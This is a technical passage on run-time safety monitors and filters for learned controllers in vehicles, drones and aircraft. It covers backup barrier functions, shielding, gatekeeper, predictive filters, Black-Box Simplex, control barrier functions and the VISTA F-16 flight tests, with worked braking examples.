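The first entry is the smallest margin along the manoeuvre, and the second shows whether the manoeuvre ends in B. The set E_H = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} is called the implicit safe set because the backup trajectory usually has no closed-form expression (*SafeSpace*, 2026). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls it the safe backward image of the backup set and says its main advantage is that it does not require computing a large control-invariant set.

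For the vehicle with comfortable braking at 4 m/s², let B contain the parked states. The manoeuvre takes v/4 seconds and v²/8 metres, so

E_H = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/8, v ≤ 4H}.

With H = 5 seconds, the vehicle needs 50 metres at 20 m/s and 12.5 metres at 10 m/s, compared with 60 and 30 metres under the three-second rule. For speeds up to 20 m/s, the resulting set is exactly the recoverable set R. With H = 4 seconds, a vehicle that starts at 20 m/s is still moving at 4 m/s at the end of the simulation, so it fails the test however far away the obstacle is. Increasing H can enlarge the set but never shrink it, and with H = 0 the set is B.

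E_H is control-invariant for any κ_S and B that meet the conditions above. Van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove this with a time-shift argument in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*. If κ_S acts for s seconds from any x in E_H, the plant reaches y = φ_s(x). The manoeuvre from y is the manoeuvre from x without its first s seconds, so φ_t(y) = φ_{t+s}(x). Because x is in E_H, the path from x avoids failure until time H and then stays in B under κ_S. The manoeuvre from y therefore avoids failure and is in B after H seconds, so y is also in E_H. This makes E_H forward-invariant under κ_S, and since κ_S respects the input limits, E_H is also control-invariant.

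This approach moves the computation from design time to run time. Simulating a drone with twelve state variables for five seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds means updating only twelve numbers 500 times, but the monitor has to repeat the simulation at every decision. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which applies the approach to the VISTA F-16 jet, adds that the margin function need not be smooth. It only has to change at a bounded rate, so it can be a signed distance or an "and/or" combination of many constraints.

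*SafeSpace* points out that a computer can check the margin only at sampled times, which makes the set slightly too large. If a drone flies at 10 m/s and the simulation uses steps of 0.1 seconds, requiring a margin of half a metre at every sample corrects this, because every point on the path is within half a metre of a sample. Van Wijk and colleagues instead assume that the samples are close enough together.

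The backup manoeuvre determines how much of the viability kernel the set covers. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) found that the set is close to the largest control-invariant set in many practical problems if the designer chooses the backup policy properly.

### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) uses the simulated manoeuvre as a takeover test and assumes nothing about the learned controller. At each decision, the monitor does the following:

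1. Simulate the learned controller for one period T.
2. From the state it reaches, simulate the backup manoeuvre for H seconds.
3. If the whole path avoids failure and ends in B, let the learned controller act for this period. Otherwise, let the safety controller act.

This is the one-period test with a simulation replacing the stored recoverable set. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves it safe by the same induction. With a period of 0.1 seconds, a vehicle holding 20 m/s passes the test at distances down to 52 metres, and one accelerating fully from that speed passes at distances down to 53.5 metres.

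For a robot that can stop, the test checks whether it can brake safely to a standstill, as in the example in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019). A single simulation covers only one possible future. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It predicts regions that should contain the true state, rather than one trajectory, and its illustration with a pole balanced on a cart draws these regions at 99.99 per cent confidence. This gives a bound on the probability of failure, but such bounds weaken over time. If each check carries a risk of 0.01 per cent, adding the risks of 1,000 checks gives 10 per cent.

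### Gatekeeper and the latest safe switching time

Shielding can reject a learned controller that is behaving safely. Suppose the vehicle is 45 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the learned controller is about to brake at 5 m/s², which would stop the vehicle with five metres to spare. The monitor simulates this braking for 0.1 seconds, followed by comfortable braking. After 0.1 seconds the vehicle is 43 metres away at 19.5 m/s, and comfortable braking from there takes 47.5 metres, so the monitor rejects the learned controller's action.

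Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". The filter judges the learned controller by whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, although the learned controller might stay safe without it. Their remedy is gatekeeper, an algorithm from earlier work that treats the moment of switching as something to search for:

1. Take the longest switching time allowed, say six seconds. Simulate the learned controller until then and the backup manoeuvre afterwards.
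2. If the path avoids failure and ends in B, accept this switching time. Otherwise, try a time one period shorter.
3. If the search finds a valid time, let the learned controller act and count the time down until the next search. If it finds none, let the safety controller act.

For the vehicle at 45 metres, a switch after 1.2 seconds is valid. By then, hard braking has slowed the vehicle to 14 m/s with 24.6 metres left, and comfortable braking needs 24.5 metres to stop it. Switching later also works, so gatekeeper leaves the learned controller in control. Gatekeeper avoids the mistake of monitors that predict only the learned controller's behaviour, because every path it accepts ends in a set where the plant can stay.

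In exchange, the fallback is weaker. At 45 metres and 20 m/s, the vehicle is outside the recoverable set of its safety controller, so its safety depends on the learned controller braking for the next 1.2 seconds as the simulation predicted. If the network reacts to an unexpected camera image and does not brake, even an immediate handover ends in a collision at 6.3 m/s. With an exact model, shielding never lets the vehicle enter such a state. Gatekeeper's safety argument therefore relies on predicting the learned controller's behaviour, which Musau and colleagues did not know how to do usefully for networks that act on images. Replaying the commands from the accepted simulation, instead of running the network again, would reduce the problem to errors in the plant model.

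According to *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025), gatekeeper is efficient because it needs only simulations, not optimisation. The choice of backup controller and backup set affects how far the resulting trajectory falls short of the optimum, so the letter derives bounds on this shortfall.

### Predictive safety filters

Gatekeeper varies the time of the switch but keeps the manoeuvre fixed. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let an optimiser plan the manoeuvre anew at every step. In the formulation that Schoellig and colleagues give for a known model, the predictive safety filter solves

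minimise ‖u₀ − u_des‖² over u₀, …, u_{N−1},

subject to x₀ = x, x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), x_i ∉ F, u_i ∈ U and x_N ∈ B,

where u_des is the learned controller's command and x the current state. Only the first command affects the cost. The others show that a rescue plan exists. If some plan that begins with u_des reaches B, the filter passes u_des unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the nearest command from which a plan does.

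For the vehicle, the optimiser finds full braking by itself, so the shortest distance at which holding speed is acceptable falls from 52 to 42 metres. At 41.5 metres, the filter would replace "hold 20 m/s" with braking at about 1.2 m/s², because full braking from the next decision onwards would still be enough. The plan has to cover the whole stop, which takes about 40 commands at 0.1-second intervals.

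If the model is exact and the filter can solve its problem once, it can solve it at every later step. After the first command, the rest of the old plan still leads to B, and adding one command that keeps the plant in B completes a new plan. The filter can also fall back on the old plan if the solver misses its deadline.

Schoellig and colleagues describe shielding as a variant of this filter that simulates a fixed policy instead of optimising. The optimised version accepts more states because it can choose any manoeuvre, and its envelope approaches the viability kernel as the horizon grows. Its disadvantage is the computation required. For a linear plant with flat-sided constraints, the problem is a quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly and reliably. For a nonlinear plant, it is usually nonconvex, and a solver may fail to find a plan that exists. The gatekeeper letter notes that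 such solvers can be slow or fail without warning.

Small model errors cause a different failure, in which the filter has no command to return. At the edge of the envelope, the plan stops the vehicle exactly at the obstacle, so if the vehicle travels one centimetre farther than predicted, no plan satisfies the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution. It tightens the constraints slightly and penalises violations instead of forbidding them. They prove that, with this recovery mechanism, the plant converges to the set of states where the original problem has a solution.

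### Keeping the last verified plan

The old plan is a fallback for the predictive filter, but Black-Box Simplex builds its whole safety argument on one. Mehmood and colleagues let the monitor store a command sequence that it has already checked, so neither controller needs a proof. In each period:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The safety controller proposes a sequence that begins with this command and continues with a backup plan.
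3. The monitor checks whether the sequence is permanently safe, meaning that the plant avoids failure while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command for ever. If so, the new sequence replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the stored one stays.
4. The monitor sends the first stored command to the plant and deletes it from the store, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the vehicle is 52 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the monitor accepts "hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake at 4 m/s²". One period later, at 50 metres, a software fault makes the safety controller propose acceleration. The monitor rejects the proposal and sends the next stored command, which is to brake. The vehicle stops at the obstacle as planned, even if the learned controller has failed too.

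The safety proof is an induction over the stored sequence. This sequence is permanently safe at the start, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. A monitor could meet this requirement by rejecting every new sequence, so Mehmood and colleagues add a transparency theorem. It shows that the learned controller's command reaches the plant in every period if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves some permanently safe continuation, the safety controller finds one whenever it exists, and the monitor accepts every permanently safe sequence. Errors by the safety controller therefore reduce performance but do not make the system unsafe.

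In the first case study, robots start evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 units and cross to the opposite side. Both controllers solve an optimisation problem at every step, and neither guarantees that the robots stay the required 1.7 units apart. To prove permanent safety, the monitor simulates the backup plan and then checks that the straight lines along which the robots would continue do not cross. With twelve robots, it rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All robots reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units.

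The researchers also replaced the simulation with reachable sets for seven robots with 28 state variables in total. Computing these sets with zonotopes took about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain measurements and 2 milliseconds with disturbances. However, a stored sequence cannot correct for errors as it runs, so an error in the measured velocity makes the predicted positions spread further with each step.

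The second case study uses simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards the centre of a circle and may choose a new strategy every two seconds. The safety controller consists of neural networks that compress the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have analysed it mostly for two aircraft at a time. The monitor requires the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

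| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks alone can also be too cautious. In the four-aircraft case, they pushed the aircraft much further from their direct routes than necessary. With 15 aircraft, the monitor produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

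The separation of 1,500.5 feet leaves half a foot for model error, though the usual limit for a near collision is only 500 feet. The monitor checked these flights by simulating a deterministic model, and Mehmood and colleagues doubt that any existing reachability tool for such systems would scale to the 240 state variables of 15 aircraft. Simulation speed is also a constraint. Their laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so in a two-second period a single processor could simulate all 15 only about seven seconds ahead, whereas crossing the largest circle takes nearly two minutes.

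### What backup barrier functions take from the envelope

The backup control barrier function method uses the same function h and set E_H but does not switch between controllers. It applies the command closest to the learned controller's, chosen from the permitted commands that satisfy a barrier condition. This condition limits how fast the margins along the manoeuvre may shrink. The plant may never carry out the manoeuvre that defines the envelope.

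To determine how the present command affects a trajectory several seconds long, the filter computes both the trajectory and how each predicted state responds to small changes in the starting state. For a vehicle with eight state variables, this adds a matrix of 64 numbers to every step of the simulation. The barrier condition applies at every moment of the manoeuvre, but implementations enforce it only at a finite number of sample times.

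### Which filter leaves the learned controller alone?

Kim and colleagues compare backup barrier functions, shielding and gatekeeper by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which a filter leaves the command unchanged. They prove two inclusions between these sets, assuming that all the filters use the same backup manoeuvre.

If gatekeeper's search horizon is at least one period, shielding's inactive set lies inside gatekeeper's. Shielding checks only one switching time, the next decision. Gatekeeper's candidate times include that one, so gatekeeper accepts every state that shielding accepts.

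For backup barrier functions, the result covers only the interior of the inactive set, relative to E_H. If a state is in this interior, the barrier filter is inactive at all nearby states in E_H. The plant therefore follows the learned controller for a short time without leaving E_H, and the backup manoeuvre works from the state it reaches. That time is a valid switching time, so gatekeeper also accepts the original state.

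The argument can fail at a boundary point. Suppose the vehicle is 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, so that comfortable braking at 4 m/s² is just enough to stop in time. The learned controller brakes at exactly that rate at this instant but more gently afterwards. The barrier filter passes the first command and corrects the gentler ones that follow. Gatekeeper intervenes immediately, because the learned controller cannot safely continue for any positive length of time. The proof also allows switching times as short as necessary, while the program tries only multiples of one period, so in practice gatekeeper may reject some interior states that the barrier filter accepts.

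The size of the difference depends on the task. In the first simulation, a vehicle moves in a plane around a disc-shaped obstacle. The nominal controller follows a line on one side of the disc, and the backup controller heads for a parallel line on the other side. Switching early may send the vehicle straight through the disc, but switching after the vehicle has passed it is harmless. Gatekeeper had a visibly larger inactive set than the other two filters.

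Two further simulations measured complete tasks, using conventional rather than learned nominal controllers. In the corridor task, a robot limited to 1.5 m/s must reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s. The backup manoeuvre is to hide in a side pocket. In the highway task, a car drives at 10 m/s in a clear lane. Its backup manoeuvre is to cross a lane containing a moving obstacle and enter the empty lane beyond it. The table gives averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

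| Task | Filter | Steps with the nominal controller kept | Reached the goal | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Corridor | Shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Corridor | Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Highway | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | Shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| Highway | Gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

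In the corridor, the robot must pass a point from which it can no longer get back to the pocket before the obstacle arrives. Shielding and the barrier function turn it back each time. Gatekeeper can accept a path on which the nominal controller reaches the goal first, because the goal region also belongs to the backup set. On the highway, the longest switching time was valid at every search, so gatekeeper never intervened and usually needed only one simulation. Running the candidate simulations in parallel reduced gatekeeper's computing time in the corridor to 1.30 milliseconds.

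These percentages show only what gatekeeper can gain when the backup manoeuvre is awkward. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the comparison, also helped to develop gatekeeper, and the tasks illustrate the weakness it was designed to remove. A backup manoeuvre that brakes in the car's own clear lane might have eliminated most of the difference on the highway. The comparison also ran only five trials per task and did not report their spread, so it gives little information about variation.

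Gatekeeper's advantage also relies on longer predictions. In the corridor, it simulated up to 10 seconds of the nominal controller and another 12 of the manoeuvre, so it needed to predict the obstacle's motion for up to 22 seconds, compared with 12.1 for shielding. On the highway, gatekeeper needed 9 seconds and shielding about 3. Kim and colleagues report no runs in which the obstacle departs from its predicted motion. They acknowledge that all three filters depend on the accuracy of the model, and that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding when the horizon is short or the search is coarse.

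### The price of a poor manoeuvre

A weak backup manoeuvre increases the distance the vehicle needs and the length of the simulation. If the safety controller brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, the envelope requires 40 metres and a simulation of four seconds. At 2 m/s², it requires 100 metres and ten seconds. Choosing the wrong manoeuvre can be worse than braking weakly, as in the example of the blocked lane change on the highway.

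The safety controller cannot always be made more aggressive, because it also has to keep the plant in B without exceeding the input limits. Van Wijk and colleagues illustrate this with the double integrator, the vehicle between two walls. Their safety controller multiplies position by 2 and speed by 1.6. Its commands stay within ±1 throughout the backup ellipse only if the ellipse is so small that a parked vehicle inside it is at most 0.33 from the midpoint. Higher gains would bring the vehicle into the ellipse faster but would violate the input limit inside it.

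Their solution is to use two controllers. The safety controller κ_S only has to hold the plant in B. A second controller κ_E, which needs no proof, steers the plant towards B from outside. The simulated manoeuvre blends them,

κ(x) = (1 − η(x))κ_E(x) + η(x)κ_S(x),

where η rises smoothly from 0 to 1 near the edge of B and equals 1 everywhere inside. The blend respects the input limits if both controllers do and the set of permitted commands is convex. Inside B it is identical to κ_S, so B is forward-invariant under it, and the clock-shifting proof applies unchanged.

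A poor expanding controller κ_E shrinks the envelope, at worst to B, but doesn't make it unsafe, because the simulation still tests every manoeuvre. For the double integrator, van Wijk and colleagues tried one expanding controller with gains 30 times higher and its output capped at the input limit, and another that approximates the fastest route to the midpoint. Both gave significantly larger envelopes than the safety controller alone within the same two-second horizon.

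They then simulated a quadrotor that must land between the walls of a narrow landing zone. All three filters kept it safe. With the standard filter, the quadrotor could not move far from the backup set and did not reach the goal. With a separate expanding controller, it came much closer. It landed only when the filter also adjusted the expanding controller's six gains during flight, always in the direction that moved the end of the simulated manoeuvre deeper into B. The invariance proof still holds with this adjustment because it treats the gains as additional state variables that stay constant during each simulated manoeuvre.

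Another way to enlarge the envelope is to start from a larger backup set, as Chun and colleagues do with polynomials. *SafeSpace* instead combines the safe sets of several backup barrier functions. For the vehicle, one manoeuvre might be braking and another swerving into a free lane. A state is safe if either manoeuvre works, and the combined set is still control-invariant because the safety controller can execute whichever one passed the test.

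### Leaving a set and returning in time

Some requirements allow the plant to leave a set temporarily. For example, a drone that finds its position by looking at beacons can lose sight of them for a few seconds, as long as it sees one again before its position estimate becomes too uncertain. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls a set recurrent if the plant always returns to it within a time limit T_max after leaving.

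Their one-dimensional example shows why invariance would be too strict. A vehicle with a maximum speed of 1 can locate itself wherever sin x ≥ 0, so regions with and without a signal alternate, each of length π. The vehicle starts at 0, its goal is 9π/2, and it may be without a signal for at most π time units. A filter that enforced invariance would stop it at π, where the first region with a signal ends, even though at full speed the vehicle can cross each gap in exactly the permitted time.

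The filter combines a reachability condition with a clock. The reachability condition requires that, from every state the plant passes through, the backup controller would bring it into the set after T_b seconds, where T_b is shorter than T_max. A barrier condition enforces this by adjusting the nominal command. The clock measures how long the plant has been outside the set and resets when it returns. When the clock reaches T_max − T_b, the backup controller takes over, and the remaining T_b seconds are just enough for the return.

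In a simulated race, a drone had to pass through two gates without going more than six seconds without seeing at least one of seven beacons. With T_b = 2.2 seconds, the backup controller takes over after 3.8 seconds with no beacon in view. This happened twice, once near each gate. The drone climbed to see one beacon and descended to see another, then completed the course.

This guarantee does not ensure that the plant avoids failure, because the reachability condition constrains only where the return ends. A drone could satisfy it and still hit a gate on the way. Returning within six seconds does not help with collisions, since a vehicle that has entered the failure set has already crashed. The scheme suits requirements that tolerate short interruptions, and a designer would have to combine it with an envelope such as E_H to keep the excursions safe.

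## Gradual intervention and handing control back

A monitor that switches between two controllers changes the command in a single step. Under the least-restrictive rule, the vehicle may accelerate at 3 m/s² until it reaches the threshold and then brake at 5 m/s², a change of 8 m/s² within one control cycle. This hard switch can be safe in the model, but it causes problems at the boundary and does not specify how the learned controller regains control.

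### Chattering and permanent takeover

Suppose the vehicle's brakes deliver 5.5 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² used in the monitor's calculation. At 20 m/s, braking raises the margin h = d − v²/10 by 2 metres per second. As soon as h passes the threshold, the learned controller regains control and accelerates. One 10-millisecond cycle of full acceleration lowers h by 0.32 metres, and the brakes take 16 cycles to restore that distance. The vehicle alternates between full braking and full acceleration about six times a second until it stops. Engineers call this rapid alternation chattering.

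With brakes of exactly 5 m/s², h would stay constant and the vehicle would brake steadily to a stop. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for linear plants. In exact arithmetic, a hard switch does not chatter when the disturbance is absent or always at its worst case. If the disturbance is sometimes milder than the worst case, the switch can chatter as fast as the disturbance changes.

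Chattering can also undermine the safety proof. Engineers usually identify a model from data without such rapid command changes, so the model's error bounds may not hold during chattering. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) warns that chattering can therefore cause the violation that the filter should prevent, and proposes a longer prediction horizon as a remedy.

A monitor that never returns control cannot chatter between controllers, but a single takeover ends the mission. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that early Simplex designs disabled the learned controller after its first unrecoverable command until a person re-enabled it. The switching algorithm of Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, also has no step that returns control. They warn that loose reachable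 sets cause unnecessary switches. Without a return step, even an unnecessary switch ends the mission.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast the plant may approach the boundary, so intervention starts early and grows. Let h be positive inside the envelope and zero on its boundary. Nagumo's condition restricts the motion only where h = 0. The barrier condition applies everywhere inside:

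dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where α > 0 is a constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. A plant that obeys the condition satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative.

The function h is a control barrier function only if, at every state, some command within the input limits U satisfies the condition. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) generalizes this definition by allowing any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 to replace αh. The definition also covers states outside the envelope, where the condition would require h to rise. Even full braking cannot raise the vehicle's h, so the vehicle meets the condition only inside the envelope, which is enough to keep it there.

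The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u ∈ U, subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where u_des is the learned controller's command. For plants whose equations are linear in the command, and with flat-sided input limits, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in every control cycle. Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada developed the approach in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping with limited actuators.

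For the vehicle, dh/dt = −v − (v/5)u, so the condition becomes

u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

Because there is only one command to choose, the quadratic program reduces to taking the smaller of the learned command and this bound. The table shows the bound at 20 m/s, with "None" where the bound is above the engine's limit of 3 m/s².

| Distance | h | Bound with α = 1 per second | Bound with α = 4 per second |
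|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | none | none |
| 70 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² | none |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | none |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | none |
| 45 m | 5 m | −3.75 m/s² | 0 |
| 42 m | 2 m | −4.5 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

At 60 metres, the filter with α = 1 forbids all acceleration, while with α = 4 it leaves the learned command unchanged. If the learned controller keeps trying to hold 20 m/s, the filter with α = 1 starts to brake at 60 metres, reaching about 3 m/s² after one second and 4 m/s² after two. The hard switch would do nothing until about 40 metres and then brake fully.

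The gradual response therefore requires extra distance, which a larger α reduces. A larger α also brings the filter closer to the least-restrictive rule and makes it similarly sensitive to timing. A digital filter holds each command for a period T, during which the margin h falls by roughly the fraction αT. With T = 0.1 seconds, α = 4 reduces the margin by about 40 per cent in one period, while α = 20 could carry the vehicle across the boundary.

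### Which functions qualify

Setting h to the distance d fails because its derivative, dh/dt = −v, does not contain the command. The barrier condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 1, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s and 10 metres from the obstacle violates this condition however hard it brakes.

A common fix is to turn v ≤ αd into a second barrier function, h₂ = αd − v, whose rate of change depends on the command. On the boundary of this new set, the vehicle has to brake at αv or harder. With α = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, it would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times what the brakes can deliver. The fix therefore works only for speeds up to 5/α. To cover 20 m/s, α can be at most 0.25, and the vehicle then needs 80 metres instead of 40. The formula d − v²/10 avoids the extra distance because it accounts for the braking limit.

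*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes the condition as the strongest possible, in that it is both necessary and sufficient for safety. Under reasonable assumptions, if any controller can keep the plant inside the set {h ≥ 0}, then h is a control barrier function on that set. The designer therefore still has to find a control-invariant set first. The quadratic program changes how the filter behaves inside the envelope but does not enlarge it.

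The Hamilton-Jacobi value V is automatically a valid barrier function. For the vehicle, V and h are the same. More generally, Borquez and colleagues prove that wherever V is differentiable, it satisfies the barrier condition for every non-negative α, because the best command never lets V fall, even under the worst disturbance. The designer can therefore change α during operation without recomputing the envelope. Earlier methods for building barrier functions from reachability required the designer to fix the parameter before the computation.

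The restriction to differentiable points matters in practice because the filter needs the gradient of V, which doesn't exist at kinks. For a simulated car heading straight for the middle of an obstacle, Borquez and colleagues used the gradient from one side of the kink, and the car passed safely whichever side they used.

### Safe but stuck

The safe command closest to the requested one at each instant may not be a good command for the task. For example, a robot that can move in any direction may have a round obstacle exactly between it and its goal. The task controller commands it to drive straight ahead. When the robot reaches the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, which is all of it. The robot stops there for good, although a small detour would take it to the goal.

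For a round obstacle, a slight push to one side frees the robot, but other cases are worse. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that the filter can create several such resting points, and that some may attract the plant from nearby states. This can happen even when the unfiltered controller would reach its goal from any state. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also analyses limit cycles, in which the plant circles for ever, and trajectories that run off to infinity. The safety proof doesn't cover any of these behaviours, and the choice of h and of the task controller affects whether they occur, so a designer has to study the filtered plant as a whole.

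### Blending two commands

A weighted average of the two commands also avoids the jump, and it needs no optimiser. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats the original Simplex switch as a special case in which one weight is always 1 and the other 0, and lets the weights vary instead. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* uses

u = (1 − λ)u_des + λκ_S(x), with λ = exp(−β max{0, h(x)}),

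where κ_S is the safety controller and β > 0 sets how close to the boundary it gains influence. On the boundary λ equals 1, so the safety controller acts alone and the envelope remains forward-invariant.

In the earlier example of the vehicle at 20 m/s and 60 metres, h = 20 metres. With β = 0.1 per metre and full braking as the safety controller, λ = e^(−2), or about 0.135. The blend reduces a requested acceleration of 3 m/s² to 0.865 · 3 − 0.135 · 5, or about 1.9 m/s². Near the boundary, the blend behaves much like a barrier filter. If the learned controller keeps requesting full acceleration at 20 m/s, h falls at a rate close to 3.2h, as it would with α = 3.2.

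Blending is attractive mainly because it does not use the gradient of h, which takes a lot of computation for aircraft models when a simulated manoeuvre defines the envelope.

Its weakness is that it alters commands that were already safe. The exponential never reaches zero, so the filter is inactive only where both controllers agree. The effect fades quickly with distance, but at 100 metres the request for 3 m/s² still becomes 2.98. A harder problem arises when the two controllers steer in opposite directions. If one steers left around a tree and the other steers right, their average leads straight at the tree until the safety controller's weight is large enough to outweigh the other command.

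### Flight tests on the VISTA F-16

The most demanding published test of a blended filter took place at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, using the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can run experimental flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports five flights with 14 test points, all completed. According to the article, this was the first time a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft had flown with a method based on control barrier functions.

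A human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits. The filter used an implicit safe set. Its backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which leads away from a forbidden area without approaching the floor or ceiling. Unlike ground-collision avoidance systems, which take over completely, the filter was meant to leave the pilot partly in control.

In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed between the limits, and λ stayed below 1 throughout. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ dropped quickly and the filter did not resist.

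The geofence test used an invisible vertical wall. The filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the wall, then held that course for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll into the forbidden area. During this time λ was close to 1, so the pilot had almost no influence. Later flights combined the wall with altitude and load-factor limits, including one ten-minute experiment with repeated attempts to break through.

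The software enforced the load-factor limits, from 0.2 to 4 g, differently, by cutting off any command outside the range. The measured load factor still exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, because the real actuators respond in a more complicated way than the simple lag in the model. These results provide little evidence about blending, but they show that a small modelling error can cause a limit to be exceeded when it has no margin.

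In the tests, leaving the pilot some authority also had a drawback: when he kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as λ rose and fell. A steeper rise of λ near the boundary would have reduced this, but the team gave priority to pilot authority. The filter also began to act relatively far from the floor, which the article describes as unnecessarily conservative.

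The flights are encouraging for learned controllers in one respect. The filter uses only the command and the state of the aircraft, so its calculation is the same whether a person or a network produced the command. A pilot who deliberately pushes against the limits also tests the filter harder than one who flies normally.

None of these tests used a neural network, however. A network can change its commands much faster than a pilot can move a stick, and it can keep returning to the same weakness in the model. The proof also assumes that the supervised command varies continuously with the state, which is not true of a network that picks from a short list of actions. Fourteen successes, even if they were independent trials, would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 20 per cent. Andrew Singletary, the first author, heads a company that develops such safety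 software, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

### Hard and smooth filters compared

Borquez and colleagues built three filters on the same Hamilton-Jacobi value, so comparing them isolates the effect of smoothness. The least-restrictive filter switches to the safety controller at the boundary. The "smooth least restrictive" filter also waits until the boundary, then chooses the command closest to the requested one among those that hold V constant. The "smooth blending" filter applies the barrier condition dV/dt ≥ −γV at all times. It solves an optimisation problem and, despite its name, does not average two commands.

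They simulated a blimp with four state variables flying at 2 m/s through a field of spheres, in wind of up to 0.5 m/s. The task controller ignored the spheres.

| Filter | Computing time per step | Command | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | shortest | jumps to the actuator limits, high energy and jerk | slight contact with a sphere |
| Smooth least restrictive | longer, but only at the boundary | lower energy and jerk | slight contact with a sphere |
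| Smooth blending | longer, at every step | no sudden switching | no contact |

The two filters that acted only at the boundary allowed contact with a sphere because the finite grid and time step made them react slightly late. The barrier condition had already slowed the approach by then. In tests with a small wheeled robot, the researchers made the first two filters act at V = 0.05 instead of 0, and no collisions occurred with any of the filters.

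The smooth least restrictive filter would not help the braking vehicle. At the boundary of the vehicle's safe set, full braking is the only safe command, so the filter cannot choose one closer to the learned controller's command. The blimp can change its height and heading independently, so it has more than one way to hold V constant.

Smoothness also depends on γ. A lower γ makes the filter more cautious, but it can also make the motion less smooth, because the filter keeps correcting the controller when the robot is in no immediate danger. With γ = 4, the blimp passed close to the spheres, but with γ = 0.75, the filter pushed it so far from them that it took a long, winding route to the goal. On the wheeled robot, lowering γ from 2 to 0.5 increased the energy used, the jerk and the total cost.

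The study also ran a conventional barrier filter that did not start from V. With its parameter set to 4, it behaved almost like the smooth blending filter, but its cost was somewhat higher because its envelope was smaller. Borquez and colleagues recommend smooth blending with a high γ because it spares the designer most of the tuning. The recommendation depends on a short control period, since a very high γ again delays the correction until the last moment.

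### When to return control

Continuous filters return control to the learned controller automatically as the plant moves away from the boundary. A switching monitor needs a rule for when to return control, and doing so as soon as the takeover condition stops holding is a poor choice.

Suppose the monitor uses the three-second envelope d ≥ 3v, and the safety controller brakes at 4 m/s². The safety controller takes over at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the obstacle, and the vehicle re-enters the envelope at 4 m/s, 12 metres from the obstacle. If the learned controller then holds this speed, the vehicle leaves the envelope at once and the safety controller has to act again. If the monitor instead returns control only when d ≥ 5v, the safety controller brakes for another half second, to 2.1 m/s at 10.6 metres. The learned controller can then hold its speed for two seconds before the next takeover.

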